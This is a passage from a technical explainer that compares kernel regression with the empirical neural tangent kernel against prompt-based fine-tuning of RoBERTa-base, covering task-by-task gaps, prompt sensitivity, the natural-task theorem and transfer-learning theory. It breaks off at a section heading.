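By these averages, the kernel solves 11 of the 14 tasks and fails on TREC, SNLI and MNLI. Malladi and colleagues count 12 solved tasks in their summary and 10 in a passage that covers both optimizers and both of the smaller training sizes. The exact count matters little, since MNLI misses the threshold by two points and QNLI exceeds it by two.

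Some of the small gaps may be noise. The RTE test set has only 277 examples, so a gap of 2.4 points is fewer than seven answers, and both scores varied by about 2.5 points from one training set to the next. On MPQA the scores varied by less than a point, so the gap of 3.6 points is probably real.

Results were similar for fine-tuning with Adam, whose scores with a prompt were always within four points of SGD's. The symmetric sign kernel fell short of Adam by 12.8 points on SNLI, 10.6 on TREC, 8.8 on QNLI and 7.1 on MNLI, so QNLI also falls below the 90% line. A stricter comparison would use SignGD, the optimizer that the sign kernels model. Fine-tuning with SignGD reached 76.8% on QNLI, against 74.2% with Adam, which widens the asymmetric kernel's gap on that task from 7.7 points to 10.3.

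### What the 90% rule hides

The rule credits the kernel with accuracy the model had before fine-tuning. On CR, RoBERTa-base with a prompt and no fine-tuning gets 86.2% right, which is 91% of the fine-tuned score and enough to satisfy the rule without the kernel.

The rule is also easy to pass when fine-tuning fails. In the standard form, with a new classification head and 16 examples per class, fine-tuning scores 50.2% on RTE and the kernel scores 48.7%. The kernel reaches 97% of fine-tuned performance, but both scores are near chance.

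A better measure is how much of fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model the kernel reproduces. At 64 examples per class, the averages work out as follows:

| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning's improvement | Share the kernel reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 10.7 | 95% |
| CR | 86.2 | 8.1 | 93% |
| RTE | 53.1 | 15.8 | 85% |
| MPQA | 68.2 | 16.6 | 78% |
| TREC | 27.4 | 65.8 | 77% |
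| QNLI | 51.2 | 21.6 | 75% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 20.6 | 60% |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 27.5 | 57% |

The gap between the kernel and fine-tuning is largest in points on TREC, but fine-tuning also improves performance most on that task. The kernel reproduces about the same share of the improvement there as on MPQA and QNLI. By this measure, it fails most clearly on MNLI and SNLI, the two three-way inference tasks.

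Because about two thirds of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, a classifier that answers "yes" to everything would get an F1 score of about 80. At 64 examples per class, fine-tuning scores 82.8 and the kernel 79.2, so it isn't clear that either has learned much.

### More training data

If a shortage of examples caused the gaps, they should close as the training set grows. With a prompt and SGD, the gaps in points were:

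| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SST-5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 3.7 |
| MR | −1.5 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| CR | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| MPQA | 6.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Subj | −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| TREC | 24.3 | 15.4 | 9.0 |
| AG News | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| MNLI | 6.2 | 8.3 | 11.0 |
| SNLI | 7.9 | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| QNLI | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| RTE | 0.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
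| MRPC | 0.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| QQP | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

TREC is the only task on which the kernel clearly catches up with fine-tuning as the training data grows. Its accuracy rises from 56.0% to 77.8% to 88.2%, and it passes the 90% rule at 512 examples per class. Even then, it makes about four times as many mistakes as fine-tuning, which reaches 97.2%. On the other 13 tasks, the average gap between the kernel and fine-tuning widens with more data, from 2.3 points to 3.1 to 4.1.

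On MRPC, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning is half a point at 16 examples per class. At 512, fine-tuning reaches 89.2 and the kernel only 80.7, roughly the score for always answering "yes". The gap at 16 was small only because neither method had enough data to learn the task, so using it to predict the match at 512 would have badly misled a forecaster.

On three tasks, the kernel fails to match fine-tuning at 64 examples per class, and using eight times as much data does not fix this. With 512 examples per class, the kernel scores 88.2% on TREC, 74.6% on SNLI and 67.4% on MNLI, which is still lower on each task than fine-tuning with 64.

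With 16 examples per class, the smallest training size, the kernel sometimes beats fine-tuning. On MR it leads SGD fine-tuning by 1.5 points, but the lead disappears at 512 examples per class. Malladi and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients hurt fine-tuning more, whereas kernel regression can give an unusual example a low weight.

Even the largest MNLI training set here, with 512 examples per class, uses only 1,536 of the 392,702 available. The trend up to that size gives no reason to expect the gap on MNLI to close with the full set, but these results don't establish how large it would be.

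### Changing the prompt

The kernel depends on the prompt much more than fine-tuning does. Malladi and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on six tasks, with 16 examples per class. The manual prompts are the ones behind all the results above. The searched prompts came from an earlier automatic search using RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of the model. A null prompt adds no words at all, only a blank after the review, and the model still has to choose between "great" and "terrible". Each cell gives the score for SGD fine-tuning and then for the kernel:

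| Task | Manual prompt | Searched prompt | Null prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.2 / 88.6 | 88.1 / 78.3 |
| MR | 83.2 / 84.7 | 80.1 / 78.5 | 82.8 / 78.7 |
| CR | 93.3 / 93.2 | 93.2 / 93.5 | 93.4 / 91.7 |
| QNLI | 62.1 / 60.1 | 58.7 / 56.7 | 59.0 / 55.8 |
| RTE | 60.0 / 60.0 | 61.6 / 57.4 | 54.1 / 55.5 |
| QQP | 62.1 / 58.2 | 59.0 / 60.2 | 57.6 / 57.4 |

On SST-2, removing the words "It was" from the prompt lowers the kernel's accuracy by ten points and fine-tuning's by one. The model, the task and the amount of data stay the same, so the poor fit comes from how the prompt poses the task. A forecaster who saw only the kernel's 78.3% might wrongly conclude that film reviews in general require the model to learn something new, though this may be true of fine-tuning with that prompt.

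The effect seen on SST-2 does not hold on every task. With the null prompt, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning is 4.1 points on MR and 1.7 on CR. There is no real gap on RTE and QQP, because fine-tuning also gets worse. Searched prompts work about as well as manual ones, with no gap above 4.2 points. Computing the kernel with two or three reasonable prompts would help show whether a low fit comes from the task or from the prompt.

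### Doing without a prompt

A larger change is to drop the prompt and use standard fine-tuning with a new head. At 64 examples per class, this usually makes the gap wider:

| Task | Standard fine-tuning | Standard kernel | Gap | Gap with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.6 | 77.7 | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| CR | 92.7 | 82.6 | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| MPQA | 83.5 | 74.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| TREC | 86.8 | 81.9 | 4.9 | 15.4 |
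| AG News | 86.8 | 85.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| MNLI | 50.0 | 42.6 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| SNLI | 61.9 | 50.1 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| QNLI | 65.4 | 54.4 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| QQP | 64.8 | 48.4 | 16.4 | 2.8 |

Malladi and colleagues point to gaps between the kernel and fine-tuning of up to 16 points without a prompt, on tasks where the gap with a prompt is only 3. The 16-point gap is on QQP, where the kernel's score varied by 19.3 points between training sets, so one or two bad fits may account for much of the gap. The two sign kernels scored 61 and 62 on QQP, about 5 points behind Adam. The film and product reviews are better evidence because the gaps there are 8 to 10 points and the scores vary much less.

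More data narrows the standard gap on those reviews, to 5.5 points on SST-2 and 3.2 on CR at 512 examples per class. It widens the gap on the inference tasks, from 7.4 points to 20.2 on MNLI and from 3.6 to 15.2 on RTE, as fine-tuning starts to learn tasks that it could barely do with 64 examples.

A prompt usually helps the kernel, with TREC the main exception. There, the kernel scores higher without a prompt at every training size, with 58.7% against 56.0% at 16 examples per class, 81.9% against 77.8% at 64, and 93.3% against 88.2% at 512. The same prompt improves fine-tuning by 18 points at 16 examples per class and 6 at 64. On AG News, the kernel without a prompt catches up at 64 examples per class and is slightly ahead at 512, by 89.1% to 88.4%.

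### Are bad prompts to blame?

Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to prompts that don't make the task resemble the model's pretraining. They think TREC's blank and colon give the model too little information about the task. In MNLI and SNLI, the blank stands between the two sentences, and filling it with "Maybe" for the neutral class makes the result ungrammatical. QNLI's prompt puts "Yes" or "No" after a question that often has no yes-or-no answer. MPQA's prompt uses "It was ___.", which works after a full sentence but reads oddly after a phrase of one or two words.

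The TREC results support this explanation. Before training, the model gets 27.4% right with the prompt, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six classes. Replacing the prompt with a trained head cuts the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning from 15.4 points to 4.9, although it makes the fit worse on most tasks.

Bad prompts explain the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning less well on MNLI and SNLI. With the supposedly bad prompts, the pretrained model gets 48% right on MNLI and 50% on SNLI, compared with 33% for guessing. Removing the prompts lowers the kernel's score by 18 points on MNLI and 15 on SNLI, but the gap at 64 examples stays about the same. A better prompt might still close the gap, but so far the only sign that the prompts are at fault is that they read badly.

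The explanation is harder to apply to QNLI and RTE. They use the same template as MNLI, with only "Yes" and "No" as answers, and before training the model scores close to 50% on both. The kernel still reaches 92% and 97% of the fine-tuned score. If success before training were the sign of a good prompt, the kernel should have matched fine-tuning less closely on these two tasks than on MNLI and SNLI. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that the inference tasks point to "a deeper mystery".

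The prompt comparison covered SST-2, MR, CR, QNLI, RTE and QQP, and it shows that a bad prompt can produce a gap where a good one leaves none. It did not cover TREC, MNLI, SNLI or MPQA, so it is not known whether a good prompt would remove the gaps on the failing tasks. One could test this by rewriting the prompts on those tasks, for example by replacing "Maybe" with another word, or by merging two of MNLI's classes so that the task no longer needs a third answer.

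The gap also tends to be larger where fine-tuning improves the model more. Among the eight tasks whose improvement is given above, TREC and SNLI have the largest improvements and the largest gaps, while CR and SST-2 have the smallest of each. This is partly arithmetic, because the gap can't exceed the improvement if the kernel does at least as well as the pretrained model. Subj is an exception, since fine-tuning raises accuracy by nearly 40 points, from a little over half to 92.9%, and the kernel still reaches 91.4%.

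### Image networks

Wei and colleagues found a similar match on images in 2022, without prompts. Of their four datasets, the gap was largest on Food-101, a collection of food photographs in 101 classes, where the kernel misclassified 21.3% of test images and fine-tuning 15.3%. The kernel therefore passes the 90% rule on all four datasets. But it still makes about 40% more mistakes than fine-tuning does on Food-101, and over 50% more on CIFAR-10.

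These networks had random output layers, whereas RoBERTa's new heads had first been trained on the task. So a kernel can fit well without reusing a pretrained output layer, at least when the pretraining was also image classification. The random layer also made it possible to use one small kernel for every class, much as the pseudo-NTK does.

Wei and colleagues also showed how to estimate the kernel's test error from the training examples alone. The method, generalized cross-validation, dates from the 1970s:

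test error ≈ training error / [ (1/N) Σᵢ λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ) ]²

Both errors are mean squared errors, N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of regularization, and the λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by N. The average in the brackets is close to 1 when strong regularization keeps the regression from fitting its labels, and close to 0 when the regression can fit almost any labels. If the average is 0.5 and the training error is 0.02, the estimated test error is 0.02 / 0.5² = 0.08.

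In their experiments, this estimate was accurate across many dataset sizes and penalties, including for a pretrained network on CIFAR-100, while most theoretical formulas failed. It could let a forecaster with few labels measure the kernel fit without holding any out. However, it predicts only the kernel's squared error, not the performance that fine-tuning would reach. These image experiments also do not establish that it works with 16 examples per class on a language task.

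### The kernel as a stand-in for fine-tuning

Even when the kernel matches fine-tuning's accuracy, the two may learn from different examples. FreeShap, a data-valuation method from Wang and colleagues, offers a partial check. It uses the kernel to estimate each training example's Shapley value, the average change in test accuracy from adding that example to training subsets of every size.

To test the estimates, they also computed the values by fine-tuning BERT, a close predecessor of RoBERTa, on many random subsets. They used 500 training examples and compared the two sets of values for 50 of them. The correlation was 0.84 on MRPC, 0.78 on RTE, 0.70 on SST-2 and 0.57 on MR. Fine-tuning for only one pass through the data, which takes less compute, did worse on every task, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.68.

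The correlations are lowest on film reviews, where the kernel's accuracy on RoBERTa came closest to that of fine-tuning. This may be because a pretrained model can already classify most reviews, so each example barely changes the accuracy and the estimates are noisier. In any case, the kernel and the fine-tuned model can have similar accuracy without closely matching in which examples matter.

The kernel's values were still useful in practice. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, checking the lowest-valued examples first uncovered the wrong labels faster than competing methods in seven of eight experiments. The benefit of using the values to choose training data depended on how much data was chosen. Training BERT on the top-valued 10% of the MR data raised its accuracy by 22 points over no training, compared with 15 for a random 10%. With only 2% of the data, a random choice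 did just as well.

They also applied the method to Llama 2 fine-tuned with LoRA, a much larger model that generates text one token at a time. Removing the examples with the highest values lowered its accuracy faster than removing those chosen by other methods, most clearly on RTE. This is some evidence that the kernel remains informative for ranking examples in a model of this kind, but it doesn't show how large the kernel gap is.

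### Newer models and other kinds of training

The task-by-task evidence dates from 2023 and covers one small model. A limited search found no comparison from 2025 or 2026 of kernel regression with fine-tuned accuracy on large text-generating models, generation tasks or preference training (training a model on people's choices between answers), though one may exist.

In the closest recent work on a language model, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA while penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. They measured the distance between the model's outputs and those of a linearized model. This distance doesn't translate into a kernel gap, because two models can produce different scores and still choose the same class. On SST-2, the distance was 2.79 and accuracy was 91.6% without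 a penalty. The strongest penalty reduced the distance to 1.71 and accuracy to 89.3%. A weaker penalty gave the best accuracy, 93.0%, but increased the distance to 3.33, so penalizing movement did not always bring the model closer to its linearization.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuned models with linearized models trained directly on the same tasks, and finds very similar performance in most cases. Training a linearized model is closely related to kernel regression, but the result depends on the optimizer and the stopping point as well as the kernel. The work focuses mainly on combining several fine-tuned models by adding up their weight changes, where the linearized versions did up to 5.8 points better.

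*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that, for models that generate text, the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if the pretrained network is wide enough. A stable kernel can still fit a task badly, so its accuracy still has to be compared with that of fine-tuning.

Generation is also harder to test. Wang and colleagues left it to future work because generative models produce an answer token by token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token answer has five million logits, compared with six for a TREC question, and the full kernel has an entry for every pair of logits. Preference training may be easier to study. Some common methods train on the difference between the log-probabilities of two complete answers. This difference is a single number per pair, so a researcher could compute its gradient and fit the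 kernel as for a two-class task.

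## Why the kernel fits some tasks and not others

A frozen kernel can match fine-tuning for two reasons. The pretrained model may already be close to solving the task, so fine-tuning has little to change. Or the model may start far from the answer but have gradients that already separate the classes, so its output can change a lot while its tangent features stay nearly fixed. Malladi and colleagues' theorem on prompt-based fine-tuning assumes the first case. Their RoBERTa-base results suggest the second also occurs, because the model starts near chance on Subj, QNLI and RTE, yet the kernel still reaches over 90% of the fine-tuned score.

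### Natural tasks

Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if the output derivative on every example goes to zero as the pretrained model gets wider. The width n, which for a transformer is the length of its activation vectors, increases while the pretraining data, optimizer and architecture stay the same. In a two-class task with cross-entropy loss, the derivative's size is one minus the model's probability for the correct label. An infinitely wide model would therefore solve a natural task with complete confidence before any fine-tuning. The prompt is part of the task, so classifying film reviews might be natural with "It was ___." but not with a blank alone.

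According to the theorem, prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task is in the kernel regime in the infinite-width limit if the network meets some technical conditions. Intuitively, a model that is already good at a task needs only a small adjustment.

The condition is strict because it covers every example. If someone has labelled a glowing review as negative, a confident model has an output derivative close to 1 on it, and a better model is further from meeting the condition. An ambiguous review, which annotators might label either way, also keeps the output derivative away from zero. Real datasets contain both kinds of review, so the tasks they define can only be approximately natural.

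### Why a small error keeps training linear

One SGD step in the two-input model f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ shows the mechanism. Take the training input (1, 0), where the output is a₁b₁ and both weights start at 1. Each weight moves by −ηχ, so the new output is

(1 − ηχ)² = 1 − 2ηχ + η²χ²

With learning rate η and output derivative χ, the kernel predicts a change of −2ηχ and omits the term η²χ². When η = 0.1, the omitted term is 5% as large as the predicted change if χ = 1, but 0.5% if χ = 0.1.

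Malladi and colleagues do the same calculation for a three-layer linear network of width n. They assume that pretraining followed the maximal update parametrization (μP), a rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates so that every layer keeps learning features however wide the network is. The change that the kernel predicts is again proportional to χ, and the part it misses is proportional to χ². Both shrink with width only if χ does, whereas in the 2018 theorem of Jacot and colleagues, width alone was enough to freeze the kernel. A network that learned features during pretraining would keep learning them during fine-tuning unless its initial error were small, and width helps only by making that error smaller.

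The proof extends this to nonlinear networks using Tensor Programs, Greg Yang's framework for tracking how the quantities in a network scale with width. A Tensor Program starts from random matrices and vectors and repeats three operations: multiplying a vector by a matrix, applying a function to each coordinate, and averaging over coordinates. As the width grows, each average converges to a fixed number. Gradients and weight updates consist of the same operations, so pretraining followed by fine-tuning is one long program. The theorem can therefore handle pretrained weights, which are not random, by treating them as the output of a program that started from random weights. A prompt adds no new weights, so fine-tuning continues the same program and differs from more pretraining only in having a small output derivative.

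The proof then has two steps. First, each update changes the output by an amount proportional to χ, so the error stays small for any fixed number of steps. Second, a small χ has the same effect as a lower learning rate. Yang and Hu had shown that a network can learn features when r = 0 and has a fixed kernel when r > 0, where r is an exponent that depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with width n. If χ shrinks like n^(−d), r rises by d, which moves the network into the kernel regime.

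The theorem doesn't give a value for d. Any positive d is enough in the infinite-width limit, but real models have a finite width. With d = 0.1 and RoBERTa-base's width of 768, n^(−d) is about one half, and halving it again would take a model 1,024 times as wide.

### What the theorem assumes

The technical conditions are:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tensor Program | The network's forward pass uses only the three operations above. |
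| Stability | Hidden activations start at a size that does not depend on width, and neither they nor the output grow with width during training. |
| Non-triviality | At least one choice of training data and loss changes the output by an amount that does not shrink with width. |
| Smoothness | The activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, and the loss has a bounded second derivative. |
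| Smoothed signs (SignGD only) | A smooth function replaces the sign function and matches the scale of the gradients. |
| Learning rate (SignGD only) | The fine-tuning learning rate, relative to the pretraining one, is proportional to the largest output derivative. |

Stability rules out networks whose output explodes, and non-triviality rules out networks that cannot learn. The full proof covers a plain multilayer network trained with SGD, and Malladi and colleagues outline how to extend it to SignGD and other architectures. Their definition of the network leaves out weight tying, in which a model uses the same word vectors for input and output. RoBERTa ties its weights, so applying the result to it depends on the outline's brief treatment of shared weights.

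A bigger limitation is that the number of training steps stays fixed while the width goes to infinity. Each fine-tuning step changes the output in proportion to χ, which goes to zero, so the total change goes to zero as well. In the limit, the model already gets every example right before fine-tuning, so the theorem guarantees kernel behavior in a case where there is almost nothing to learn. This is a plausible explanation for product reviews, most of which RoBERTa-base gets right before fine-tuning, but it does not explain the good fit on Subj.

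### Comparing two sizes of RoBERTa

Malladi and colleagues propose testing whether a task is natural by comparing the output derivative in two pretrained models that differ only in width. They ran this low-compute test on nine tasks with RoBERTa-base (width 768) and RoBERTa-large (width 1,024), without any fine-tuning. The table gives the average output derivative for each.

| Task | Base | Large | Change |
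|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| MR | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| CR | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| MPQA | 0.38 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| Subj | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| QNLI | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| RTE | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| MRPC | 0.56 | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| QQP | 0.49 | 0.52 | +0.03 |

The output derivative falls on four tasks, stays the same on two and rises on three. MR is the only clear success. SST-2 shows no change, although it also consists of film reviews and uses the same prompt as MR.

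These results neither confirm nor refute the theorem's condition, because the two models differ in depth as well as width. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and RoBERTa-base has 12, so the improvement on MR could come from the extra layers. The rise on Subj could also come from the extra layers, if they made the model less confident with that prompt and greater width alone would have helped. Malladi and colleagues point out this problem and note that public models with different widths but the same depth are hard to find.

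The difference in width is also small. If the output derivative shrank like n^(−0.1), going from 768 to 1,024 would lower it by 3%, from 0.32 to 0.31, which is barely visible at two decimal places. The test also uses an average, whereas the definition requires the output derivative to vanish on every example. The average must therefore fall for a task to be natural, but even a clear fall would not be enough to show that it is. The nine tasks also do not include TREC, MNLI or SNLI, on which the kernel does worst.

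The output derivatives for RoBERTa-base alone follow the kernel gap more closely than the changes do. At 64 examples per class, the gap is below one point on the three tasks with an output derivative of 0.32 or less, and between 1.5 and 5.5 points on the six tasks with 0.38 or more. This agrees with the idea that a small initial error helps, but a model that starts well also leaves less room for a gap.

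### Error, curvature and gradient size

The theorem describes a limit. For a model of a given size, the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, κ = ‖f₀ − y*‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖², is more informative because it combines the initial error with two properties of the network. One can build it up in three steps:

```
distance the parameters must move     ≈  ‖f₀ − y*‖ / ‖Df‖
resulting change in the gradient      ≈  distance × ‖D²f‖
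that change relative to the gradient  ≈  distance × ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖  =  κ
```

The parameters have to move farther when the initial error is larger, and the gradient changes more along the way when the curvature is higher. A larger gradient helps because the parameters need to move less and a given change in the gradient is proportionally smaller.

The criterion can underestimate how much the model's gradient changes if the error lies in a direction where the gradient is small. Chizat and colleagues derive it by comparing the relative change in the gradient with the relative fall in the loss, and they simplify the result by assuming that the model can reduce its error along its largest gradient. Suppose the two-input model, which starts at x₁ + 0.01x₂, has to learn y = x₁ + x₂. The initial error is 0.99 and κ is about 0.5, which puts the relative change in the gradient at a quarter of the relative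 fall in the loss. But the whole error is in x₂, where the gradient is a tenth of its size in x₁. Without the simplification, the relative change in the gradient is 2.5 times the relative fall in the loss. If an error of the same size were in x₁, the ratio would be a quarter, as κ implies.

Chizat and colleagues also prove a bound for squared loss. After K gradient descent steps of roughly the largest stable size, the model's output differs from that of its linearization by at most about K²κ times the initial error. With κ = 0.01, the bound equals the initial error after only ten steps. Real fine-tuning uses smaller steps, so the bound grows more slowly with each step, but it is still too weak to show that a long run stays in the kernel regime.

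Setting a randomly initialized network's initial output to zero and multiplying its output by a large factor α forces lazy training, because κ shrinks like 1/α. This does not carry over directly to a pretrained model, whose initial output is not zero. Multiplying the output by α also scales up the pretrained predictions, and the error grows with them, so κ levels off at ‖f₀‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² instead of going to zero.

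### What the head contributes

A randomly initialized head violates the natural-task condition at any width. Its scores are unrelated to the labels, so on a two-class task the output derivative starts at about one half or more, no matter how good the pretrained model is. The theorem then offers no guarantee, but the kernel may still fit, as it did for Wei and colleagues' image networks.

Malladi and colleagues cite a related result by Yang and Hu. In the infinite-width limit, if a network is pretrained in the kernel regime and then given a new random head, fine-tuning it is equivalent to training from scratch. This is because pretraining leaves the hidden activations as they were at random initialization, so the new head gains nothing from it. The success of standard fine-tuning therefore suggests that real pretraining involves feature learning.

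Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning*, examined how the head's initial error affects the rest of the model. Let z(x) be the activation vector that the head receives, V the head's weights, yₙ the one-hot label of training example xₙ, and pₙ the model's predicted probabilities. For a linear head, one step of gradient descent on N examples changes the activations by

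Δz(x) ≈ (η/N) Σₙ K_z(x, xₙ) · Vᵀ · (yₙ − pₙ)

Here K_z is the eNTK of the model below the head. The last factor, which Ren and colleagues call energy, is the prediction error. With two classes, its length is 0.71 for an undecided prediction and 0.14 if the correct class has a probability of 90%. They bound the total change in z by a quantity proportional to the average energy at the start of fine-tuning, and describe this bound as loose and dependent on approximations.

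Their experiments varied the energy by training the head alone for different lengths of time before fine-tuning the whole model. With an image network pretrained on ImageNet, the best final accuracy came from stopping the head's training before it converged. They repeated this in a small network for handwritten digits, using seven lengths of head training, and then combined every body with every head. In runs with little or no head training, the body's activations had changed unpredictably, and heads from other runs did not work on it. With longer head training, the bodies were almost interchangeable.

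The same model can therefore change a little or a lot on the same task, depending on how long the head was trained first. This weakens the link between a poor kernel fit and feature learning, because energy depends on the training error, not the test error. With 16 examples per class in a two-class task, a linear head on 768 activations can almost always fit all 32 training examples exactly. That leaves little energy, so the activations may barely move even if the head does badly on new inputs and the kernel fit is poor.

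The size of the head matters as well as its error. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, split the kernel of a model f(x) = Vφ(x) + b into two parts:

```
K(x, x′) = P(x, x′) + F(x, x′)

P(x, x′) = (⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ + 1) · I      from training the head
F(x, x′) = V K_φ(x, x′) Vᵀ              from training everything below it
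```

Here φ(x) is the vector of last-layer activations, K_φ is its eNTK and I is the identity matrix. P is the kernel of training the head alone, and F is what fine-tuning adds. The change in the activations is proportional to V, and the resulting change in the output is proportional to V squared, so when the head's norm is large, a small change in the activations is enough to change the output. Tomihari and Sato found on RTE that training the head alone increases its norm much more than fine-tuning the whole model does. Training the head first therefore reduces the change in the activations both by lowering the error and by increasing the head's norm. The larger norm can also make the predicted probabilities less reliable, which Tomihari and Sato correct by rescaling the outputs.

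The effect of head size doesn't always go in this direction. In a model with one activation φ = 1 and one head weight v, raising the output by 1 in the kernel regime changes the activation by v/(1 + v²), which is 0.10 for v = 0.1, 0.50 for v = 1 and 0.10 for v = 10. The activation changes most when v and φ are of similar size. When the head is small, P dominates and most of the change in output comes from the head, while with a large head, a small change in the activation is enough.

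In the decomposition, Tomihari and Sato also derive a nonzero change in the activations φ while keeping the kernel fixed, so a change in activations alone does not prove that the tangent features changed. Their derivation assumes that one pass through the data in the kernel regime approximates fine-tuning, so it can explain how training behaves within that regime but not when training leaves it.

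### Where Adam differs

The natural-task theorem depends on updates that shrink with the model's error. SignGD's updates do not, so the theorem relies instead on an assumption about the learning rate, which practitioners who search for the best learning rate have no reason to satisfy. Malladi and colleagues think this explains AG News, where the kernel solves the task but fine-tuning with Adam does not follow kernel dynamics. They suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept fine-tuning in the kernel regime, and that the search led to a larger one because it scored better.

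The sign kernel is not exact for batches because the effect of one example depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose three examples in a batch have gradients of +3, −1 and −1 for some parameter. Their sum is +1, so SignGD lowers the parameter. Taking the sign of each gradient before adding would give −1, and the parameter would rise.

Littwin and Yang (2023) also used Tensor Programs to show that no kernel describes general Adam training with large batches. Malladi and colleagues take this to mean that the reduction of Adam to SignGD is crucial for observing kernel dynamics. A kernel gap is therefore weaker evidence for a forecast under Adam than under SGD, because part of the Adam gap may come from late training that no fixed kernel could follow, even on a task that suits the pretrained model well.

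### Similarity between pretraining and the task

The explanations so far concern how far the model has to move. Theories of transfer learning address the second reason the kernel can fit a task well, which is that pretraining has already given the model the right directions.

In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) analyze networks that train on a source task and then on a target task. The networks use a scaling similar to μP, so they learn features despite their infinite width. One parameter sets how strongly features change on the source task, and a second sets how strongly they change on the target task. They use "fine-tuning" to mean setting the second parameter close to zero, which freezes the features after pretraining.

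Their simplest case is a linear network with D inputs, in which both tasks are linear functions of random inputs. With unlimited source data, pretraining adds a single strong direction to the kernel, namely the direction β of the source task:

K(x, x′) ∝ xᵀ(I + (s/D) ββᵀ)x′

The strength s increases with the amount of feature learning during pretraining. This kernel covers only training of the output layer, so it corresponds to P in Tomihari and Sato's decomposition. Let ν be the number of target examples divided by D, with ν below 1, and let α be the alignment of the two tasks, which is 0 for unrelated tasks and 1 for identical ones. Their formula for the test loss on the target task simplifies to

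L = (1 − ν) · [1 − α²(1 − 1/(1 + sν)²)]

Without pretraining, the loss would be 1 − ν. Pretraining reduces only the part of the target that lies along the source direction, which is the fraction α². For ν = 0.25 and s = 9, the losses are:

| Alignment α | Test loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.07 |

A moderately similar source task helps surprisingly little. At α = 0.5, only a quarter of the target lies in the direction that pretraining strengthened, and the network has to learn the rest as if it had never been pretrained.

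Limited source data can make pretraining harmful, because the kernel strengthens a direction that is partly noise. Lauditi and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks on polynomial tasks and real image datasets. When source data was scarce and pretraining had changed the features strongly, letting the features change again on the target task often worked better. This is the closest these theories come to the forecast's premise, since a kernel shaped by the wrong source data fits badly and feature learning repairs it. But language-model pretraining is far from a single linear task and would strengthen many directions at once. The formula describes a mechanism and doesn't predict scores on MNLI or TREC.

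The directions in which the two tasks differ also matter. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, study ordinary linear regression that starts from the source task's weights θ_S and has to reach the target's weights θ_T. Gradient descent can change the weights only along directions that the training inputs span. In all other directions the model keeps its source weights, so its expected squared error is

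‖Σ^(1/2) P⊥(θ_T − θ_S)‖²

where P⊥ picks out the directions that the training inputs don't cover and Σ is the covariance of the target inputs. A linear model has constant gradients, so this is also the error of unregularized kernel regression that starts from the pretrained output.

Shachaf and colleagues simulated two cases with the same total distance between source and target tasks. When the tasks differed only in directions where the inputs vary a lot, the error was higher with very few examples but soon dropped to zero with more. When they differed only in directions where the inputs vary little, the error started lower but persisted over more examples. On pairs of handwritten-digit tasks with 15 training examples, a bound that accounts for these directions explained 89% of the variation in test error, compared with 68% for the plain distance between the tasks.

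The same pattern might explain why TREC behaves differently from MNLI and SNLI. The kernel catches up on TREC as the training set grows, as it would if the missing part of the task lay in the kernel's strong directions. Large gaps remain on MNLI and SNLI, which would fit tasks that depend on weak directions. One could test this by measuring how much of each task's labels lies along the kernel eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

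The two theories define task similarity differently. Shachaf and colleagues treat tasks as similar when their answers are similar. Lauditi and colleagues' formula depends on α only through α², so a target task that reverses every answer of the source task (α = −1) is as easy as an identical one.

Swapping the two label words in film-review classification would separate the two reasons for a good fit. If "terrible" stands for positive and "great" for negative, RoBERTa-base starts at 21% accuracy on SST-2 instead of 79%. The task is no longer natural, since a better pretrained model would be more confidently wrong. But the kernel stays the same, because both gradients in the inner product change sign. Kernel regression that leaves out the pretrained output would therefore reach the same accuracy as before. If fine-tuning also reached its usual accuracy, the kernel would match it even though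 the model starts far from the answer, so a small initial error could not fully explain the good fit on film reviews.

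## Whether a poor fit goes with changed features

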